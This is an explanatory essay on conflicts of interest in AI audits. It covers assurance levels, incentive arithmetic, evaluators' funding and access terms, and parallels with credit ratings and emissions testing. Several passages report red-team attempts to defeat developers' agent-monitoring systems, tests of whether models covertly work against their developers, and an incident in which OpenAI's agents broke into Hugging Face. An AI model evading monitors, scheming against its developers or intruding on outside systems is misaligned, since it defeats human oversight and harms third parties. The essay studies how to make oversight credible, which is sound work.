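# Conflicts of interest in AI audits, and whether rewards for accuracy can remove them without inviting collusion

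## The parties to an AI audit and what each stands to gain or lose

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the company that built it, and produces a report that other people can act on. Those people (customers, regulators, insurers, the public) usually have to trust the auditor, because the model and the records behind it are confidential and they cannot repeat the work themselves. The auditor often depends on the audited company for a fee, and nearly always for access. This is a conflict of interest, because the auditor's job is to judge accurately but the auditor can gain by favoring the company.

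### What an audit examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a process in which a qualified party methodically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, then vouches to others that the claims are true or that the organisation meets some standard. This work includes evaluation, which measures something, such as how well a model writes working exploit code, and verification, which checks a particular claim, such as how much computing power a company says it used in training. A third-party evaluation of one model's hacking skill can therefore be part of an audit, but it is not an audit by itself.

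Auditors may look at a model's capabilities, at the safeguards around it, or at the company's conduct. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes a routine in which a developer's own staff assess capabilities first and safeguards second, with outsiders confirming or supplementing either step. An auditor of conduct would check whether staff ran the tests that the company's own policy requires before a release, and whether anybody acted on the results. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, because an auditor can be right about the flagship product and miss a riskier model that the company uses only internally.

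Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood, divides assessors differently in his notes on third-party risk assessment. Some generate facts, for example by trying to get past a safety filter. Others analyse existing evidence, as the evaluator METR did when it reviewed a risk report that the developer Anthropic had written about its own models. The second kind depends on the developer for evidence, no matter who pays for the assessment.

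How much an audit can reveal depends on time and access. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to show readers how confident they can be in an audit's conclusions. They acknowledge that their cost figures are rough guesses.

| Level | Time and access | Can catch | Can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several model versions from outside, some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
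| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view of model internals, safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in unsampled systems; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1m or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
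| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate audit teams, tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, even over small hidden training runs | Evasion methods nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at AAL-1 and judged the top two levels not yet feasible. At AAL-1 the auditor largely trusts the company's statements, and at AAL-2 the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively lying. Brundage and colleagues require funding from someone other than the audited company only at AAL-3 and above. So at the levels within reach, the developer may well be paying for the audit, and the auditor is least able to detect deception.

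### Who does the work, and for whom

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes three types of audit, conventionally distinguished by who performs them. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, the auditor is someone with a contract at stake, or someone that party hires. For example, a public agency buying a face-recognition system might commission a check for bias before it signs. In a third-party audit, someone engages ostensibly independent outsiders to do the audit.

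First-party audits have the advantage that staff can see everything. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, judged internal evaluation more mature at the time than independent evaluation, but warned that companies may go easier on themselves than an outsider would. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) makes a similar case for external audits, saying they correct for the subjectivity of developers judging their own systems.

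Papers disagree on how to classify the most common kind of auditor, a firm that the developer hires to test its model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls such a firm an external auditor and reserves "third-party" for auditors the company did not hire. *AI auditing* (2024) classifies any auditor under contract with the audited company as internal. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) counts the work as self-assessment unless there are robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) extends "second-party" to another team inside the same company. Raji and colleagues conclude that one should look at the actual arrangements rather than the labels, above all at who picks the auditor and who pays.

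Professional codes define independence as freedom from compromising interests and relationships, and treat it as something an auditor either has or lacks. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) instead proposes grading it from 0 to 3. People reviewing their own work score 0, a second team under the same management scores 1, a separate firm that the developer pays scores 2, and an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access, scores 3. Two separate grades cover whether the auditor's AI tools share components, and therefore blind spots, with the system under audit, and whether anyone could have tampered with the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. Even a regulator's auditor would therefore score 0 if it used the developer's own model to review logs that the audited system wrote about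 itself.

### An invented release

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a model ready to release. The release is worth $100m to the developer, but there is a 10% chance that the model has a serious flaw. A proper audit costs the auditor $0.5m, finds a serious flaw 80% of the time when there is one, and never raises a false alarm. The auditor receives a $2m fee whatever the verdict, and future contracts are worth another $6m to it. The developer can release the model only if it passes the audit.

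A careful auditor finds a flaw in 8% of audits and passes the model in the other 92%. In 2% of all audits, the auditor gives a false pass, calling an unsafe model safe. A careful auditor's pass therefore lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 2.2%, while a pass from an auditor who did nothing leaves it at 10%.

A false pass is worth $100m to the developer, at least until the flaw causes damage and lawsuits. A false alarm, an adverse verdict on a sound model, costs it the same amount. Developers also gain from rigorous auditing in general. Brundage and colleagues mention that it can find faults before they become costly incidents, win the trust of hesitant customers, and provide evidence for use in court. But a developer can want audits to have a reputation for strictness and still want its own model to pass.

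The auditor has no share in the $100m. A false pass hurts the auditor only if someone discovers it, while a negative verdict, correct or not, may upset the client immediately.

The public bears the harm from a false pass, goes without a useful product after a false alarm, and has no say in choosing the auditor. The example doesn't specify how large the harm from a false pass would be, but if the developer's $100m counts as a gain to society, an honest audit is worth its $0.5m cost only if a flawed release would do more than about $106m of damage. The damage from the kinds of risk that frontier audits mostly address, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks, could plausibly be far higher.

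The payer's stake depends on who is paying. When the developer pays, the payer's stake is the same as the developer's. An insurer pays claims after a false pass and forgoes a premium after a false alarm, so it loses money from either kind of error. A competitor, or a claimant in a lawsuit, may just want an unfavorable result.

### When the developer pays

Suppose the developer renews the auditor's contract after a pass and drops the auditor after an adverse report. An auditor who does the work and reports honestly can expect $7.02m, which is the fee, less the cost of the work, plus a 92% chance of the $6m from renewal. An auditor who does the work but keeps quiet about any flaw gets $7.5m, and one who signs without doing the work gets $8m. Honest auditing therefore earns, on average, a little under $1m less than signing without doing the work. An auditor who finds a flaw stands to lose much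 more, because reporting it leaves $1.5m and keeping quiet leaves $7.5m.

An auditor can have a conflict of interest without being bribed or paid according to its findings. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the results, but that this rule is not enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. Even an evaluator funded entirely by donations needs the developer's permission to see the next model, and so has a reason to soften its conclusions. These incentives can influence auditors without their being aware of it.

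### Effort that nobody sees

An idle auditor ends up $0.98m better off than an honest one. Of that, $0.48m comes from the contracts that an adverse report would lose, and the other $0.5m is the cost of the work. Saving that $0.5m would tempt an auditor even if the payer did not care about the verdict. Economists call this problem moral hazard. Someone who bears the cost of effort that others cannot observe has reason to put in less than they promised. Having a neutral body pay the auditor would remove the $0.48m incentive but not the $0.5m one.

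Shirking lowers the chance that an auditor catches a fault, and leniency lowers the chance that the auditor reports a fault once caught. Ghanem and Al-Bander multiply these two chances to get an audit's yield, provided the evidence is sound enough to show the fault at all. They assume rather than measure the chance of reporting, setting it at 0.6 for an internal team and 0.9 for an outside firm that the developer pays. If the chance of catching a fault is 80%, as in the example, a 0.9 chance of reporting it would bring the yield down to 72%.

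It would take a payer a long time to identify and drop bad auditors by watching their results. Even if every missed flaw came to light after release, an auditor who never looks at anything would have a 35% chance of issuing ten passes in a row without being proved wrong, compared with about 80% for a careful one. Ten audits are too few to tell the two apart with any confidence.

In practice, flaws can stay hidden, and developers change their systems after the audit, so a later failure proves little about the quality of the audit. Brundage and colleagues report that most evaluations run under confidential, individually negotiated contracts, and that published accounts often leave out the method. Buck points out that an assessor may also publish a reassuring conclusion based on evidence readers cannot see. This protects trade secrets but leaves readers unable to judge the reasoning.

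### When the payer hopes for a bad verdict

If the payer instead profits from an adverse finding, as a competitor might, and renews the contract only after one, an honest auditor can expect $1.98m, because flaws turn up in only 8% of audits. An auditor who skips the work and invents a flaw gets $8m. On these figures, the incentive to be too harsh is about six times the incentive to be too lenient, because most models in the example are sound and an honest auditor usually gives the developer the result it wants.

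The developer limits an auditor's severity by challenging false alarms. It has the model, can rerun the test, and has $100m at stake in exposing a bogus finding. Nobody with that kind of access has a motive to expose a false pass. If the hostile payer rewards only flaws that the auditor can demonstrate, the auditor earns nothing extra by inventing one, and honest work earns $1.98m, almost as much as the $2m for idleness. A slightly more generous contract from the hostile payer would make the auditor work hard, which the developer's money does not do.

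The developer can also protect itself by refusing to let the auditor in, which works against fair critics as well as unfair ones. Suppose that without the model's internals and the company's records the auditor finds only 40% of flaws. A pass then leaves a 6.3% chance of a flaw instead of 2.2%. According to *AI auditing*, auditors with no contract struggle to get the information they need and are exposed to corporate retaliation once they publish. Regulators have more leverage, but the extent of their rights can be disputed. The EU's AI Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools". The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed draft rules specifying that this includes model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It expects the added precision to limit the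 risk of long legal battles.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do, and that disputes go to arbitration. Buck argues that if assessors mark a developer down for secrecy, outsiders can no longer take the score as a best guess at the actual risk, and the developer can tell its staff that the assessor has no idea what is going on. He gives the example of AI Lab Watch, a project that graded developers on safety. It at first rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind said they found the ratings less credible as a result. But if assessors instead fill the gaps with their best guess, any developer doing worse than people suppose is better off disclosing nothing.

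## How frontier AI evaluators are paid, let in and allowed to publish

At the end of 2026, developers still choose which outsiders examine their models, and they largely set the terms. No law required an outside examination when NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* appeared that autumn, and the EU's AI Act only recommends one to large developers. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord and pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is one page long and voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". CNBC (2026) pointed out that nobody had settled who would fund these evaluators, how much they would see or how they would report.

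The evaluators are far smaller than the AI companies they evaluate. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that there are a few dozen evaluators worldwide. METR, perhaps the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

### Where the money comes from

METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. Donations fund it, and they have grown quickly. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of about $71m over six months. Its contributions for all of 2024 were $13.6m, according to the tax filing that CNBC consulted.

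METR disclosed in a report quoted by NPR that it can use developers' products without paying for all the computing power it consumes. It said that this and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to keep relations with AI companies "cordial". METR also works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some developers' staff, and some of the people involved in that evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR says it has recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that balances its need for expertise against possible bias.

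Some of this is hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers. An evaluator that turned away everyone with a friend at a developer might not have enough people to do the work.

METR has received free computing since its early days. In an early post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had given it computing credits and some non-public access for informal trials. It also said that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. METR's role has since grown a good deal, but it still needs the developers' cooperation, as it did when it started out as a research group.

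Other evaluators are businesses. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40m funding round in August. Irregular, a security company that has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic, raised $80m from investors in 2025. Investors' money lets a firm survive losing one developer's fee this year. But investors also expect it to grow, and AI developers are obvious customers.

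The consulting firm Accenture has the clearest conflict of interest. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would directly pay for embedded staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test safeguards and check whether Anthropic's models behave as intended. Accenture also sells Anthropic's products. Anthropic said the companies' expanded commercial partnership included an Accenture business group dedicated to Claude, training for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and joint products for corporate clients. Neither company's press release about the evaluation mentioned a possible conflict, according to NPR.

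Accenture is large enough to do without Anthropic's evaluation fee, but a damning report on Claude would hurt sales of a product that thousands of its consultants have trained to sell. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic lists independence among the things an evaluator needs, and says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The Accenture group built around Claude does not seem to meet that test. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and says that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources.

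### What an unpaid evaluator can lose

An evaluator can still gain by signing without looking when the developer pays it nothing. Suppose that, in the invented release, donors support the evaluator and there is no $2m fee. Their support is worth $6m over the coming years, as the future contracts were, and it funds work that requires access to the developer's models. If the developer invites the evaluator back only after a pass, honest work is worth $5.02m on average, while signing without looking is worth $6m.

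The gap is $0.98m, the same as when the developer paid. The auditor received the old fee either way, so it never affected the choice between honesty and leniency. That choice depended on future work, which a developer can withhold from a charity as easily as from a contractor. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, made much the same point to CNBC. He said that not getting paid is only part of the matter, and that an auditor also has to ask whether its business will dry up after an unfavourable report.

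For METR, the figures in the example are probably too pessimistic. It works with more than one developer, so losing Anthropic would not end its research, and its donors may well value an evaluator willing to lose access. Anthropic and OpenAI have also publicly promised to let evaluators in, so if METR left and explained why, the developer would have to explain itself too.

METR has published findings that developers might have preferred to keep quiet. Its publications describe a three-week attempt in March 2026 to defeat some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring its AI agents, and a similar exercise at OpenAI in October with someone from Redwood. Both found new vulnerabilities. This is decent but limited evidence that METR isn't simply flattering its hosts, because a developer usually wants to know about a hole in its monitoring and can repair it. A report that a finished model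 was unfit for release would be a much harder test of the relationship.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Reuters reported in mid-October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. A person familiar with the talks said the company had recently become more open in negotiations, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

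Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions that it can challenge publicly |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what an employee on Anthropic's risk assessment teams sees | Much the same as the second tier |

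Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is a little generous, because Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank cannot choose its regulator.

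Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, namely customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly and describe the kind of information removed, without revealing the content. Readers cannot check for themselves whether METR's objection is right.

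This is a change from METR's earlier reviews, which relied on material that Anthropic handed over. For a pilot review in October 2025, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For the company's February 2026 risk report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a copy of the report with five passages that the public version omits, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Reviewers who rely on such material may miss things they don't know to ask about, which someone with an employee's access could look for directly.

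SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, has weaker terms. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval for whatever it publishes. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. There may be sensible reasons to start small with a new partner, particularly on weapons. But Anthropic will decide after reading SecureBio's conclusions about it, so the prospect of better terms works much like the prospect of a contract renewal. Although nobody has suggested that Anthropic will reward a favorable review, SecureBio can't be sure that it won't.

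The top tier also seems smaller than Anthropic first suggested. NPR reported that the embedded evaluators from Accenture would have employee-like access. In October Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

### What OpenAI allows

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Later that month the company published seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, under one of them, the company should have time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because publishing an unfixed vulnerability helps attackers. But a delay can also keep bad news from coming out until after the model has been released and customers have started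 to depend on it.

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations.

| Assessor | Task | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Assessors may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward); a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is to follow | Scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
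| Transluce | Judge OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | No publication of results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI pays Transluce no fee but covers computing costs and provides devices and temporary workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what it received.

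Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which covers nearly everything an embedded assessor learns. Anthropic's list of permitted redactions is much shorter. Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as independent.

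The ban on publishing anything about internal-only models may matter more than the redactions. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks of losing control arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release, and that testing the finished version could not have caught the failures behind recent incidents. If Apollo is right, embedded evaluation is most useful for the models that evaluators cannot publish anything about. The board committee will hear about these models and can act, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

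Six Apollo researchers are working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold material for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, apply the same rule to redactions. OpenAI may still ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion.

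Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds the logs, it can report this. If it doesn't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined a request and how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps mistaken gossip out of a published assessment, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether Apollo can publish anything that left no written trace. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement.

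Goodfire's role looks least like an audit. The company will use its own software to help OpenAI's researchers debug training runs, and will publish some of what it learns along the way. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but reporting impartially on a possible buyer is still awkward.

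Critics said these arrangements fell short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and has given each assessor different terms. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, noted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

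The critics are right that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce itself says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. But the pilots go well beyond what outsiders used to get, which was often a short look at a finished model just before release, and Mowshowitz welcomes them even though he agrees with the criticism. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking the assessments to its commitments under the White House accord. Those commitments are much easier to meet than Altman's pledge, because the accord calls for an independent evaluator but, according to the accounts published so far, doesn't specify what that evaluator must be able to see.

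Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment after the pilot, in early 2027, with broader access and details still to be agreed. So Transluce, like SecureBio, will be writing about a company while hoping for better terms from it.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

An evaluator's access depends partly on what employees feel free to say. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. A spokesperson said they had violated company policies "on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two evaluators who investigated the attack.

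Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and were worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

The published accounts don't settle who is right, and they may not contradict each other. An employee could break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something useful in good faith. Either way, an engineer who has seen two colleagues lose their jobs, and has heard them blame their conversations with evaluators, has a reason to say less to the next evaluator, even if the engineer thinks the dismissals were probably justified.

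This makes the rules on interviews in Apollo's agreement more important. If an employee not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. But an employee with something embarrassing to report may not want the company to know about the conversation. METR's October proposal asked for private interviews. Von Arx thinks such conversations are valuable because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing.

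### Time, and the AEF-1 standard

Developers can also limit an evaluation by allowing little time for it. Outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

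Developers rarely disclose such limits in their own reports on new models. AEF-1, a voluntary standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, is meant to make them public. It sets "minimum operating conditions", and evaluators who adopt it answer a list of questions about the conditions they worked under and their conflicts of interest.

According to SecureBio's disclosure on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model before release. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the five days, then received only four.

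A short deadline can make a report more favorable even when nobody is dishonest and the auditor reports everything it finds. If the rush halves the share of flaws that the auditor catches, a pass is as weak as evidence as it was in the invented release when the developer kept the auditor out. Readers who don't know how long the test took can't distinguish this pass from one based on a longer test.

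The disclosure at least lets a careful reader discount the result, but the standard does not give SecureBio the missing 16 days. If SecureBio had refused to proceed without them, OpenAI could have released Astra with no outside test of its biological capabilities, or asked a less demanding evaluator. As long as evaluators compete for access, each has a reason to accept terms that all of them consider too tight. They might get more time if enough of them refused to work below the AEF-1 minimum, but nothing in SecureBio's account suggests that this has happened.

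The Hugging Face investigation had the same problem. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, to examine what its agents had done. METR took no payment. The team initially had two days on site, and later invitations brought the total to six. It had so much material to review that it had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability its report described as much worse than those of human researchers. Greenblatt later wrote that the output of the agents doing the analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Evaluators with only a few days on site have to leave some material unread, and their choice of what to skip can affect the findings as much as redaction can.

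### FrontierMath

An earlier dispute shows why evaluators now disclose so much. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing models. OpenAI had funded it and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's agreement with OpenAI prevented it from disclosing this until around 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was funding the project.

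After a contractor complained online in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch acknowledged that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping some back to check results independently. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it that April. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one announced in December, and OpenAI may have used more computing power or a different selection of problems.

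OpenAI's money probably paid for a better test than Epoch could have built without it, and nothing public suggests that the payment depended on how o3 performed. The harm came from keeping the arrangement secret. When OpenAI announced an impressive score on a test that it had financed and could largely read in advance, people who thought FrontierMath was an independent measurement had no way to know that they should be more cautious. Epoch could have taken the same money and given OpenAI the same access, but disclosed both from the start.

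## How the payer's interest gets into the findings

Even if readers had known that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, they could not have told how much difference the money made. Nobody seems to have good figures on this for AI, but there are better ones for credit rating agencies, garages that test car exhausts and expert witnesses, who all sell verdicts to people with a stake in them. In most of these cases, as far as anyone knows, the payer did not ask for a false verdict.

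### Choosing a lenient auditor

A payer that can choose among several auditors can hire the most lenient one without having to influence any of them. Raji and colleagues, who reviewed evidence from other audited industries, report that car owners do this when they can pick their own inspector, and that inspectors then compete by lowering their standards.

Choosing which report to publish helps the payer even if every auditor is honest and equally good, because auditors won't all miss the same flaws. In the invented release, a careful auditor misses a serious flaw 20% of the time. If the developer hires two such auditors, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes only the more favourable report, the chance that at least one of them passes a flawed model is 36%. With three auditors it is 49%. After a published pass, the chance that the model is flawed is 3.8% with two auditors and 5.1%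 with three, compared with 2.2% after a single audit. If the developer had to publish both reports and could release the model only after two passes, that chance would fall to 0.4%. A second audit can therefore make a pass much stronger or noticeably weaker evidence, depending on whether the developer can withhold the less favourable report.

The credit industry calls this rating shopping. A rating agency grades bonds, which are tradable loans, by how likely the borrower is to repay. The borrower, called the issuer, usually pays for the rating. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) cites the US securities regulator's finding that the agency typically gets its fee only if it issues the rating. The paper also quotes a president of Moody's, one of the largest agencies, who acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

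In their model, a bond is equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad bonds default. The agency announces its fee, gets an imperfect signal of the bond's quality and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer then decides whether to pay for publication. Some investors allow for the agency's incentives, while others take ratings at face value. If a highly rated bond defaults, the agency's reputation suffers. Over a broad range of assumptions, investors and issuers together do worse with two agencies than with one. Two ratings could give investors more information, but the issuer pays to publish only the favorable ones and sells to the investors who take them at face value.

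The agency in the model inflates ratings more when more investors are trusting, when it is less likely to be caught, and when the issuer brings large or repeated business. Bolton and colleagues cite other research consistent with this, including a finding that ratings of mortgage-backed bonds were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom.

They also examine a plan that New York's attorney general and the three main agencies agreed on, under which issuers pay upfront regardless of the rating. In the model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings. But issuers can still shop for ratings unless agencies have to disclose every rating an issuer requests. An agency that has already been paid may also put less effort into getting the rating right, which is the same problem as with the idle auditor.

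### The hope of repeat business

An auditor with an upfront fee can still hope for the next contract. Suppose it has found a serious flaw and must decide whether to report it. If it reports the flaw, it loses future income *F* with probability *p*. If it hides the flaw, it pays a penalty *L* with probability *q*. An auditor that cares only about money hides the flaw when

*p* × *F* > *q* × *L*.

Suppose an auditor finds a flaw. If it reports the flaw, there is an 80% chance that it loses $6m of future contracts. If it hides the flaw, there is a 30% chance that the flaw is exposed and costs it $10m. The expected cost is $4.8m for reporting the flaw and $3m for hiding it, so the auditor hides it. Reporting would be the better choice if the penalty were above $16m, if the chance of exposure were above 48%, or if the future contracts were worth less than $3.75m.

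The probabilities here are the auditor's own guesses, so a developer that would never punish an honest report still gets a lenient one if the auditor wrongly expects punishment. The chance of exposure also depends on the finding. If experts could reasonably disagree about how serious a flaw is, it will be hard to prove later that the auditor hid anything. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected penalty is only $1m. Repeat business should therefore distort close judgements more than clear-cut ones.

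Vehicle emissions testing comes close to this set-up. New York State licenses private garages to do the tests and fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. With the price fixed, a garage can still attract customers by making the test easier to pass. Garages make most of their money from repairs, which can bring in more than $2,000 a year from one car. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 and found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

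Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on which other factors the analysis controlled for. Only 7% of cars fail, so even the lowest figure means one extra rival turns about one failure in 100 into a pass. New garages, which had few regular customers, were especially lenient when they faced competition.

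Garages are not located at random, so areas with many of them might have higher pass rates for reasons other than competition. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's. These garages have no customers to lose, and nearby rivals did not make them more lenient. Competition also had little effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages, and a larger effect on tests of cars whose results are easiest to manipulate. These findings are more consistent with garages being lenient to win repeat business than with the obvious alternatives.

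Competition was making garages more lenient even though the state enforced its penalties. In 2010 it revoked 66 garages' licences and suspended another 109, after nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks and some customer complaints.

An auditor is less likely to lose a client over an adverse report if the client has no other auditor to turn to. In the example, cutting that chance from 80% to 20% reduces the expected cost of reporting the flaw to $1.2m, so the auditor reports it. Chile's vehicle inspections provide some evidence. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, find that misreporting appears as soon as a second inspector enters a market. Giving each market to a single inspector lowered approval rates and emissions without making the service worse. But Chilean drivers have to get an inspection, whereas an AI developer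 with only one strict auditor to choose from could, for now, release its model without an audit.

### What happened when Standard & Poor's changed who paid

Rating agencies used to charge investors. That became harder in the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying let investors pass ratings around without paying. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), did so in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

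Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, safer borrowers can't explain this change.

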